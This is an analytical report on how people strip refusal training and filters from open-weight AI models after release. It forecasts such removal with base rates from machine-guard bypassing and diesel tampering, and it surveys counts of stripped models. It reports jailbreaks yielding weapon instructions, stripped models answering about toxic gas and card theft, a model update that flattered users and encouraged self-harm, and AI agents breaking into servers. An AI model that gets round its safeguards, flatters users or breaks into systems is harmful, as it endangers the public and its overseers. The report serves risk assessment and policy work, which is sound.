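# Removal of AI safeguards after release: how it is forecast and whether designs can be required to resist it

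## Safeguards, the people who can remove them, and what a forecast must predict

Developers of large AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a weapon, and often add filters that block harmful questions and answers. People who obtain a model after its release can often remove these protections. Safeguard removal is a deliberate, lasting change of this kind. Developers and regulators try to predict it because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

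A recent case is Google's Gemma 4, which Google published for anyone to download, with training meant to make it refuse harmful requests. The developer of a removal program claims to have taken out its safeguards within 90 minutes of the release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation. His word is the only evidence for that figure. The reporters tried removing the safeguards from an older model, Meta's Llama 3.3, themselves. After less than ten minutes' work without specialist hardware, the altered copy discussed the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had refused to do. Google responded that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

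### Where a safeguard sits

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model answers a question. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model to teach it the language of medical notes. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can change any behavior that depends on them, including whether the model refuses a request.

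A built-in safeguard is trained into the model's weights. The main example is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An external safeguard is separate from the weights, and is usually a program that checks the user's question or the model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful.

How far an outsider can alter a model's safeguards depends on how the model is released. ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models, which run on the provider's computers while the customer sends text and gets text back. The provider keeps the weights and the filters, can watch for misuse, and can close an account. Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Many people call such models "open source", though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, points out that most of their developers do not release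 the training code and data.

An external safeguard such as a filter is barely a barrier on a downloaded model, because whoever runs the model also runs the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls the filter trivial to disable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees but still considers filters shipped alongside open weights useful, because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers, and give companies something to build into their products. Most of the argument about removal concerns built-in safeguards, since these are part of the model file itself.

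Some providers, including OpenAI, somewhat blur the distinction between hosted and open models by letting customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's own service. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers got past safeguards this way. However, the provider still holds the altered model on its own machines and can switch it off.

### What does not count as removal

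A prompt that tricks a model does not change its weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Mindgard, a company that tests the defences of AI systems, spent a week using prompts to get past the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mindgard obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. The next person to download Kimi 2.6 still got a model with its refusals in place and would have had to repeat the trick. A stripped model, one whose built-in safeguards somebody has deliberately removed, needs no trick, and its maker can give the file to anyone.

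People also misuse models that nobody has altered. CBS News reports that Anthropic disclosed that users had worked with Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Outsiders cannot change Claude's weights, so these users had the same model as every other customer. Anthropic found them because their traffic ran through its own systems, and it banned their accounts.

Accidental loss is harder to tell apart from removal, because the change to the weights lasts just as long and only the intention differs. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless material from up to five fields and measured how often each refused harmful requests before and after. The refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points. Programming data lowered one Llama model's rate from 78% to 14% but barely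 changed a Qwen model's.

The same researchers trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its score on general safety tests fell by only 4 points. But when tested on prompts written to draw out unlawful discrimination, it refused none of the prompts and cited attributes such as sex or religion in 96% of its answers. These are single runs by people who make a repair library, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, also found a decline. A medical version of the larger of two Qwen models scored 4.85, compared with 6.40 for the model it was adapted from.

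Some ordinary adapted copies of a model will have weaker safeguards even if nobody intended it, and their owners may not know. Forecasters can treat this accidental loss as the minimum to expect.

### Who can remove a safeguard, and why

Four kinds of people handle a model after its developer lets it go.

| Actor | What they do | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Puts a model to use in a product or service, as a bank does with a loan assistant | Hosted model: the provider's settings and the deployer's own software. Open-weight model: everything |
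| Downstream modifier | Changes a model after release without being its original developer | The weights and any filter that came with them; on some hosted models, the provider's fine-tuning service |
| Redistributor | Copies or repackages a modified model that somebody else made | The finished file and the page that offers it |
| End user | Asks the questions | Prompts only, unless the user also downloads the weights |

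One person can fill all four roles with an open-weight model in an evening, but more often the roles are filled by strangers. Casper and colleagues describe long chains of modification and redistribution, often across several countries, that make it hard to determine who should be held responsible for a harm. A redistributor may have no opinion about safeguards and just pass on what people want to download.

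People's motives for removing safeguards range from mundane to murderous. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate users, as happened at Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of downloadable models, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into its servers. When its staff investigated, the safeguards on advanced hosted models blocked their reverse engineering as if it were an attack, so they used open-weight models to help, CBS News reported. CBS News did not report that the staff removed any model's safeguards, but the case shows why a defender might want a model without them.

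SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes a security company that sells access to models with their safeguards removed, for testing defences against realistic attacks. The company is therefore a deployer, and its customers need neither the weights nor the hardware to run them. Customers can add their own limits, but the company had no robust identity checks when SC Media wrote about it.

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR investigation published by WXXI News, reports a wider range of reasons for removing safeguards. A counterterrorism researcher suggested that police might use a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack. The developer of one removal program objects on principle to "this very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable. Several people on X said they made pornography with modified models. On a cybercrime forum, a user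 who wanted help with scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a removal program. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

No one knows how common each of these motives is, because people run the models on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they ask. A forecast therefore can't assume that most people who remove safeguards are criminals, or that most are researchers.

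### Resistance and non-removability

Tamper-resistance is the degree to which removing a safeguard takes effort, money or skill, or lowers the model's quality. A safeguard that an expert can remove in a minute may still stop someone who gives up after an afternoon, so a claim of resistance means little unless it specifies the attacker and their resources.

A safeguard is non-removable only if no one can remove it at all while keeping the model useful. The definition includes usefulness because an attacker who ruins the model while removing the safeguard gains nothing. Even a hundred failed attempts do not prove that a safeguard is non-removable, since the next attacker may know something the others did not, and one successful removal disproves the claim.

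Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can at best make removing them onerous. If they are right, a law requiring safeguards that cannot be removed would in effect ban open weights. The law could instead require some level of resistance to removal, but that would need a way to measure resistance.

### Six questions for a forecast

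"Will the safeguards hold?" is too coarse to forecast. It breaks into six questions, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Will someone remove the safeguard? With an open-weight model this turns on the most determined person who has the file, and the average user hardly matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month by the count in Casper and colleagues. Suppose that each download independently carried a one-in-a-million chance of a successful removal. The chance of at least one success in a month would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%. Downloads overstate the number of people, but the sum shows why "most users will never try" is weak comfort.

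2. How soon? If the answer is 90 minutes, nobody has time to prepare. If it is a year, defenders can fix some of the weaknesses that the model might help to exploit.

3. At what cost? Money is part of it, along with skill and any damage to the model. The head of Alice, a company that tests AI models for their developers, told NPR that the work once took a senior specialist at a leading laboratory and now takes a laptop worth about $400, in WXXI News' version of the story. The lower the cost, the larger the group that the first question has to cover.

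4. How widely will the result spread? A stripped copy on one private machine is a different hazard from one on a public site, and Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under a single common label for such copies when CBS News looked.

5. What can the stripped model still do? Taking away refusals adds no knowledge. A model that never learned how to make a poison will answer the question willingly and wrongly. Developers can check this with a removal test, in which they or an outside tester remove the safeguards and measure what the model can then do. The difference between the dangerous help it gives with its safeguards and without them is the safety gap.

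6. How much does that add to existing risk? This is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other models and public sources.

A model's safety gap can be much larger than its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to what already exists. Suppose a model gives useful help on 5% of a set of dangerous questions with its safeguards and on 60% without them. Its safety gap is 55 percentage points. If an older model that anyone can download already helps with 58% of the same questions, the new release adds only about 2 points. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each acceptable compared with the one before, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

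### Why the forecast has to come before release

OpenAI has released both hosted models and models with open weights. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. Other people had copies on their own machines, and no reliable method exists for stopping them from using those copies.

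Partial remedies remain after a release. A hosting site can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though motivated people will find a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a developer can offer a safer replacement and hope that users switch to it. The developer cannot make them install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the problem as international because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed, and the safeguards come off fairly easily. It lists tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its research priorities.

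The answers also change after release. The safeguard stays the same while removal methods get cheaper, so a test that uses only today's methods will overstate how long the safeguard lasts. Marginal risk, however, tends to fall, because a capability that is rare when a model comes out may be common later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Forecasters should therefore state the period a forecast covers.

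When Moonshot introduced its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had cut material about hacking from the training data and would publish the weights by November 4. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the cuts. Nobody outside the company has verified those numbers, and the reduced model still beat its predecessor. Moonshot says it does not want to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a claim about marginal risk. Until it publishes the weights, it can still act on evidence, including a forecast, that the claim is wrong.

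## What happened to removable safety devices on machines, vehicles and other products

Open-weight models have existed for only a few years, so forecasters who want a longer record have to look at other products. People have taken guards off machines and emission controls off trucks for decades. How often they did so can serve as a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. Percentages have been published for German factory machines and American diesel pickups, but both are less reliable than they look.

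### Guards on metalworking machines

A lathe or a press usually has a guard around its moving parts, often a door with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. Workers sometimes disable the switch or remove the guard so that the machine runs anyway. In the early 2000s, inspectors for Germany's statutory accident insurers kept reporting serious injuries on machines altered this way. But the insurers' statistics had no code for a bypassed guard, so nobody knew how common bypassing was.

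Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, estimated how many protective devices on machines workers had bypassed. They could not inspect all of the roughly 133,000 member firms in the metal trades, so they collected 940 responses to a short questionnaire. About 65% came from inspectors and company safety specialists, and the rest from other people on training courses. Respondents estimated that workers had bypassed nearly 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. The safety specialists who worked inside companies gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

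The figure of around 37% for protective devices defeated on machinery is an estimate by informed people, not a count. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, has published the questionnaire, which asked what percentage was bypassed "in your opinion". Later accounts present the estimate as a fact. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a newsletter on safety standards, reported that the study "has shown" the figure, and DGUV later described it as proof that workers had bypassed more than a third. The people surveyed may remember the bypassed machines better than the others.

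Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed device or a worker pointed one out, which gave the researchers a sample of 202 machines. The sample is useful evidence of how and why people bypass devices, but it can't show how common bypassing is, because every machine in it had a bypassed device. Bypassing a device took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases needed no specially made or purchased tool. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to do it.

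Of the 100 machines whose safety devices people bypassed during automatic operation, 60 had no safe way to do the manual work that production required, so operators had little choice. The other 40 did have a safe way, but operators often complained that the guard blocked their view or slowed them down. Apfeld and colleagues doubted some of the complaints about visibility, because coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece on a machining center even with the door open.

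In 69% of cases, people who had bypassed a device for a particular task left it bypassed for normal production, although they could usually have restored it quickly. Operators also saw less danger in bypassing than inspectors and safety specialists did. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the added hazard at 2.53 on average, compared with 4.23 for the inspectors and specialists. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because someone who works at a bypassed machine for years without an accident concludes that it is safe. Twenty-seven accidents had happened on the 202 machines, though not necessarily because of the bypass.

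### Emission controls on diesel pickups

Modern diesel trucks carry filters, catalysts and software that cut their exhaust pollution. US law forbids removing these controls or knowingly selling parts made to defeat them. Owners still remove them to save on maintenance or to get more power or better fuel economy, according to *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

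EPA staff could not inspect the trucks, so they estimated the number altered from sales records. Removing the hardware almost always requires new engine software, called a tune, and sellers restrict each tune to one vehicle at a time. EPA therefore counted each sale as one altered truck. The records came from 26 companies and were gathered in about five years of investigations into tampering between 2009 and 2019.

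When a manufacturer had reported its own sales, the staff used that number. When they had only a distributor's records, they assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the product's sales, depending on how many other shops offered it, and scaled up. A thousand recorded sales would become about 1,333 trucks at 75% coverage and 4,000 at 25%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption.

The records alone gave 352,109 trucks, and scaling up raised the estimate to 557,478. EPA compared these numbers with the roughly 3.8 million heavy diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later registered in 2016, giving shares of 9% and 15%. The report's summary uses the 15% figure, but the 9% figure depends on fewer guesses.

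EPA states that neither figure is an estimate of the national rate. The count leaves out 12 other product lines that staff knew of but had no sales data for, and trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. Both omissions lower the count. The figures could also be inflated, because some buyers may never have installed what they bought, and the comparison sets a decade of sales against a single year's registrations.

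About half of the removals happened by the time a truck was three years old, and more than 85% by age eight. These ages are also estimates. The staff calculated them from each product's year of sale and the average model year of the trucks it fitted.

The share of trucks altered is also a poor measure of the harm. A truck with all its controls removed emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as before. EPA calculated that the 557,478 altered trucks would pollute as much over their lifetimes as more than 9 million extra trucks with working controls. That is about two and a half times the whole fleet in the comparison, so the minority of owners who altered their trucks would account for more pollution than the majority who didn't.

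Tesla's driver-assistance system reminded drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. In 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered a company to stop selling a steering-wheel attachment that suppressed the reminder. The case shows how easily a buyer can defeat an elaborate safeguard, but not how often buyers do so. The attachment left Tesla's software unchanged, so in the terms used for AI models, using it was closer to evading a safeguard than to removing one, except that the driver had to attach the device only once.

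### Predicting a bypass from the work

Safety engineers try to predict bypassing while they are designing a machine. ISO 14119, the international standard for the devices that link a guard to a machine's controls, directs designers to look for reasons people might have to defeat these devices. DGUV lists a German rating scheme for the same purpose. The designer asks, for each of the machine's tasks, whether the operator can do it with the guard working and whether it would be quicker or easier without the guard.

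One of the machines that Apfeld and colleagues describe is an automatic lathe. Work on it includes normal production, clearing faults, and polishing a part with abrasive cloth.

In normal production the door stays shut and the operator only watches. If the window is clear, bypassing the door gains little.

Clearing faults is different because the operator has to stop the machine, open the door and restart it each time. Suppose the guard adds two minutes to each stop and the lathe jams 15 times a shift. The operator loses half an hour per shift, and a bypass that takes 12 minutes to set up would save that time. Unless something else deters the operator, the designer should expect a bypass within days.

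Polishing is worse still, because the operator has to reach the turning part and the setup mode that allows this runs too slowly for the job. The task is impossible with the guard working as intended, so operators defeat the guard and polish at production speed. A designer can predict this bypass with near certainty and can see that a mode with a suitable speed and some other protection would prevent it.

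That remedy has limits. Some machines have a special mode for watching the process with reduced protection, but Apfeld and colleagues report that operators often misuse it. The 69% figure is also relevant, because an operator who defeats the guard for polishing will probably leave it defeated for everything else. The worst task on the list therefore largely determines whether the machine runs with a working guard all day.

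Apfeld and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should first remove the need to bypass guards and then make bypassing them harder. They argue that as long as people can do their work only by getting around a guard, extra obstacles will just change how they get around it.

### Defining resistance by tools, time and money

European law already required that nobody should be able to defeat a guard easily. EN 1088, the European technical standard that preceded ISO 14119, defined "easily" as by hand or with a readily available object. It listed screws, needles, pieces of sheet metal, keys, coins and the tools needed to use the machine. A 2005 draft amendment added screwdrivers, wrenches, hex keys and pliers. The drafters were asking manufacturers to stop a worker with ordinary tools and no special preparation.

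US engine rules take a similar approach to adjustable parameters, settings that alter how an engine runs and what it emits. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) did not treat a setting as adjustable if the maker had permanently sealed it or if people could not normally reach it with ordinary tools. If a setting was adjustable, the regulator could test the engine with it at any point in its range. The maker could therefore either keep emissions low at every setting people could reach or block access to the high-emission settings.

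The current version of this idea is section 1068.50 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Highway, Stationary, and Nonroad Programs* (2008). Under this section, whether a setting is "practically adjustable" depends on the tools, time and money needed to change it. A related rule for heavy vehicles, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Other requirements*, allows the regulator to choose any specification within the practically adjustable range "during any testing".

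This approach sets a level of effort, treats any change that takes users less effort as already made, and tests the product in that state. It does not require settings to be impossible to change. A removal test on an AI model follows the same logic when it measures what the model can do after an attacker has spent a stated amount of effort on it.

### Whether the requirements reduced removal

The German evidence is discouraging but weak. Apfeld and colleagues report more bypassing on machines built since 1995, when the European Union's Machinery Directive became binding. They suspect that manufacturers, unsure how to comply, enclosed their machines so thoroughly that the work became harder, and operators bypassed the guards in response. If so, a safety requirement that didn't account for users increased bypassing.

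However, the evidence for an increase comes from the 202 machines, 58% of which dated from 1995 or later. This would show that workers bypassed safety devices more often on newer machines only if those machines made up less than 58% of all machines in use, and the study does not give their share. Many of the newer machines may also have fallen short of the standards. Because the bypasses were easy, the researchers infer that manufacturers had not used the hidden or permanent fastenings that had been in the standard for years.

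One comparison points the other way. The short questionnaire also asked how often workers bypassed particular types of device, although one insurer used a trimmed version without that question. Respondents thought that workers seldom bypassed light curtains and laser scanners, which stop a machine when they detect a person, but named doors with mechanical switches as a particular problem. The sensors may be harder to defeat, or they may get in the way less. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

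Since 2006 the rules have become stricter, and both makers and users of machines now have duties to prevent bypassing. DGUV nevertheless reports that accidents continue and that safety experts in many industries still see the practice. These reports don't show whether the problem has shrunk.

The truck figures also don't show whether some types of emission control were more likely to be removed than others. EPA sorted the altered trucks by the type of control they had carried, and the largest group, 116,478 of the confirmed cases, had carried the newest and most complex type. But EPA did not compare each group with the number of trucks sold with that type, so its figures give no removal rates.

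Neither the German insurers nor the American regulator measured removal before and after a requirement for resistant design took effect, so it is unknown whether such requirements lower removal rates, even for products that regulators have overseen for decades. The truck figures show that hundreds of thousands of altered trucks remained on the road despite a ban on removal, which carried civil penalties of up to $4,819 per violation for individuals and ten times that for dealers.

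### Who pays when someone alters a product

American courts have had to decide whether a manufacturer is responsible when a customer removes a safety device and someone gets hurt. In two decisions, New York's highest court answered this question differently for a product's design and for its warnings.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine so that it could run a continuous product through. A 17-year-old employee's hand went through the hole and into the machine. A jury found the machine's manufacturer partly responsible, but the court threw out the verdict. It held that a manufacturer must sell a product that is safe when it leaves the factory, but need not design one whose safety features nobody can get around. If a customer substantially alters a safe product and the alteration causes an injury, a claim for defective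 design fails, even if the manufacturer might have foreseen the alteration.

*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) involved another 17-year-old, who lost his hand in a meat grinder at a grocery store. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but the guard had come off while the store owned it, and nothing on the machine warned against using it without one. The court accepted that such an alteration could defeat a design claim, but ruled that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn. A warning costs far less than a redesign, and a manufacturer is well placed to learn after the sale what customers do to its product.

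Under these two decisions, a maker that knows customers remove a guard may have to warn people, but that knowledge does not oblige it to build a guard that stays on. Courts in some other states give more weight to whether the maker could foresee the alteration. Whether AI software counts as a product for such purposes is a separate question.

A warning is also less useful on an AI model than on a meat grinder. The person who reads a grinder's warning is the one whose hand is at risk. Someone who removes a model's safeguard to plan an attack already knows what it was for, and the people in danger will never see the warning.

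### How far the comparison holds

Pickups are more like open-weight models than lathes are. A worker who bypasses a lathe's guard mostly endangers himself and his colleagues, but a truck's exhaust harms strangers, as a misused model would. Truck owners also rely on specialists. EPA identified 32 manufacturers of the software that makes it possible to remove emissions controls, and their customers did not need to know how it worked.

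AI models differ from trucks and factory machines because a model stripped of its safeguards can be copied. Sellers restrict each tune to one vehicle, so altering 352,109 trucks required 352,109 sales, and the agency made its count from the invoices for those sales. Somebody had to spend those 12 minutes on each factory machine. Whoever removes a model's safeguards only has to do it once and can then post the file, which any number of people can download at no extra cost and without an invoice.

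These removal percentages should not be used directly in a forecast about AI. If 9% of truck owners remove their emission controls, the other 91% of trucks still have them and pollute less. But even if only 9% of the people who download a model could remove its safeguards, just one of them would have to share the result for everyone else to be able to get a copy without safeguards. The history does support expecting that someone will try, since large numbers of ordinary people broke federal law for better fuel economy.

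Motives also differ. A badly designed guard annoys its operator on every shift, while a model's refusals may never bother someone who uses it to write emails. The share of users who want a stripped model should therefore be smaller than the share of operators who want a guard defeated. The engineers' task-by-task method still applies. A developer can list the legitimate jobs that a model refuses, such as the reverse engineering that hosted models blocked for Hugging Face's staff, and ask whether users have another way to do them. Fixing those refusals would take away one reason to remove the safeguard, but it would not affect people who want to cause harm. The machine studies offer no guidance on such people, because operators don't defeat guards in order to get hurt.

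Some of the technical remedies for machines don't carry over to open-weight AI models at all. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that a machine's control system could check whether the door opens when it should and stop the machine if it doesn't. They add that the operator must have no access to that part of the program, a condition that an open-weight model can't meet because anyone who downloads it has access to all of it.

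Nobody inspects a model that runs on a private computer, whereas factories have inspectors and the American regulator could demand sales records from the companies it investigated. Even with those powers, the German insurers had to rely on opinions about how common bypassing was, and the American regulator declined to give a national rate.

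## Counts and reported uses of models with their safeguards removed

Many people who remove an AI model's safeguards upload the result to a public site, usually Hugging Face. Researchers can count these uploads, which gives forecasters a partial record of removals that misses models kept on private computers. Three studies have tried to compile this record, and their totals differ mainly because they counted different things.

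### The latest count

10a Labs, an AI security company, published the most recent study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. Its staff searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to sort them. GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant. It labelled 3,471 as originals, whose uploaders had removed the safeguards themselves, and 8,164 as repackaged copies. The rest were blends of several models or collections of training data.

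Redistributors usually repackage a model by compressing it, storing each weight less precisely so that the file fits on an ordinary computer. Originals had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, but a few popular ones raise that average. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one uploader's 192 originals, and without that uploader the average is 1.9.

Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. The largest produced 36% on its own and takes requests from the public. The owner of the third says he is on the largest account's team, so the 52% may come from two groups. Removal itself is spread across many more accounts. At least 1,055 had published an original, and 61% of those had published only one.

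No person checked how GPT-5 sorted the candidate uploads, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the model was wrong. If GPT-5 misjudged 5% of the candidates, nearly 900 uploads would be in the wrong group. Comparisons between months are more reliable than the totals if GPT-5 made mistakes at a similar rate throughout.

### The jump after an automated tool

In late 2025 a developer released a program that removes safeguards automatically. Uploaders published about 89 original models with safeguards removed per month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after it.

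The program accounts for only part of the rise. About 54% of the new originals in early 2026 came from it, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those uploaders may have used the program without mentioning it, since 21% of all originals gave no sign of the method. Because 89 is an average, the monthly count may also have already been growing during the earlier period.

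The program seems to have brought in new people. The number of accounts with at least one original stripped model rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. About half of the program's users published more than one stripped model, compared with a quarter to a third of people who used fine-tuning.

A forecaster who extended the earlier average in October 2025 would have underestimated the counts for the following months almost fourfold. They could not have told from the earlier counts that someone was about to make removal much easier.

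Labels on Hugging Face also suggest rapid growth in the number of models with their safeguards removed. WXXI News reported that the site listed over 6,000 models under a common label for one type of these models, up from about 600 in 2024. But uploaders choose the labels themselves, so part of the increase could come from wider use of the label rather than from more such models.

### Why the three studies disagree

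Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reported 11,598 models without safeguards by July 2025, eight months before 10a Labs' data ended. They started with 1,218 models that they knew lacked safeguards and traced the models derived from them. If someone had adapted one of these models using a collection of toxic text, their software would infer that the new model also lacked safeguards, even if its page didn't mention them. A keyword search would miss such a model.

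The count included any model without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them. The most downloaded model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had no moderation to begin with. Compressed copies made up 8,647 of the 11,598 models, or about three quarters.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) used a keyword search and found 8,608 models on 1,303 accounts by September 2025. One keyword was "roleplay", so the search could also pick up models that were tuned to play characters in a fantasy game, for example, but whose refusals were left intact.

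| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total | Check by testing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, and their copies | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies | None |
| Lin and colleagues | July 1, 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598, about 75% of them copies | 84 of the flagged models |
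| Sokhansanj | September 9, 2025 | Models with certain keywords in their names, tags or descriptions | 8,608, copies included | 20 models |

Most of the disagreement between the counts comes from copies. Without them, Lin and colleagues' list shrinks to 2,951 models, while 10a Labs' monthly average implies about 1,600 originals by the same date. The remaining gap exists because 10a Labs started its count in 2024, listed blended models separately and looked only for deliberate removal of safeguards.

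10a Labs' count of originals is the closest to the number that a forecast of safeguard removal should use, since each original should represent one act of removal. But it counts uploads, so someone who publishes several versions of the same stripped model is counted several times.

### Which models people strip

People mostly remove safeguards from models that are already popular. In 10a Labs' data on uploads with an identifiable parent model, 52% of those derived from Western models were based on Meta's Llama, and 80% of those derived from Chinese models were based on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models' share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability, since most of the prolific uploaders show no particular preference for Chinese models.

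About 41% of the uploads had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. There is therefore much less evidence about the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home and which would matter most if they had dangerous abilities.

Microsoft's Phi models may be an exception to the rule about popularity. Their share of Sokhansanj's list fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. A loss of interest in Phi could also explain the fall, so the share alone is poor evidence of tamper-resistance.

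### Why downloads are not users

Sokhansanj's 8,608 models had 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million at the time for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both numbers overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a freshly rented computer every weekday for four weeks can add 20 downloads. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person.

Software also downloads models without anyone intending to use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, which fetches an old model as part of its own testing. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team had access to its internal records. Unlike the public totals, their counts included each user at most once a day and, for many of their analyses, excluded downloads of models more than a year old.

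Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are original releases from two developers, Mistral and EleutherAI, and they account for about 40% of the total. Downloads of these seven are not evidence that anybody wanted a model with its safeguards removed, and some of the seven are old enough that routine software may be fetching them.

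Download counts can also understate use. A company might download a model once and use it to serve ten thousand customers, but Hugging Face would count only one download. Its count also leaves out anyone who got a copy somewhere else, and Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other hosting sites.

### The Financial Times investigation

The Financial Times report of May 2026, which The Irish Times reprinted, brought these numbers to a wider public. Three of its figures come from the developer of the removal program, who said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. The third is the 90 minutes he claims for Gemma 4.

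10a Labs' data allow a rough check on the first claim. If the program's share of new originals stayed near 54%, it had produced about 800 originals by early March and perhaps 1,200 by mid-May. The developer's figure of 3,500 would be too high for originals alone but is plausible if he included repackaged copies. His download figure averages about 3,700 per model and has the same weaknesses as any other download count.

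The reporters removed Llama 3.3's safeguards themselves and also ran tests with Alice, a testing company. In those tests, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed answered a question about spreading a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The article includes no expert assessment of whether the answers would have worked.

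Google said that its open models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses its models' capabilities and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently mitigate that risk. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta disputed that outsiders can remove the safeguards. Both companies rely on judging before release what a model could do if misused.

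### Applications built on stripped models

To study demand for models with their safeguards removed, 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and identified 1,643 applications that used or recommended such a model. About 37% were general chatbots, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up about 16%.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. The malicious category covers tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include much that is merely crude. The report has no figure for harmless applications, so the ambiguous category could include both private diary assistants and poorly disguised scam tools.

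Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious uses. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub projects and agreed that 229 used a model without safeguards. They considered 14 of the 229 (6%) malicious. Eleven of those were for erotic role-play and three for erotic stories. They judged that most of the 229 had benign purposes.

The two shares are hard to compare because the studies searched at different times and defined malice differently. A human reader could also have dismissed as a joke something that a language model would take literally. A forecaster who needs a single number should treat the range from 6% to 25% as a measure of how much the share depends on the definition of malice. Neither share estimates how many users have criminal intentions, because an application with one user counts as much as one with thousands.

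New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the acceleration began before the automated removal program came out. 10a Labs links the acceleration to the growth of Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models at home, and 43% of the applications mention Ollama. If that is right, the difficulty of running stripped models limited demand more than their supply did. A forecast of how widely a stripped model will spread should therefore consider whether ordinary people can run it, as well as how quickly someone will strip it.

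10a Labs found 110 applications connected to the messaging service Telegram. People with no technical skill can use these just by sending a message.

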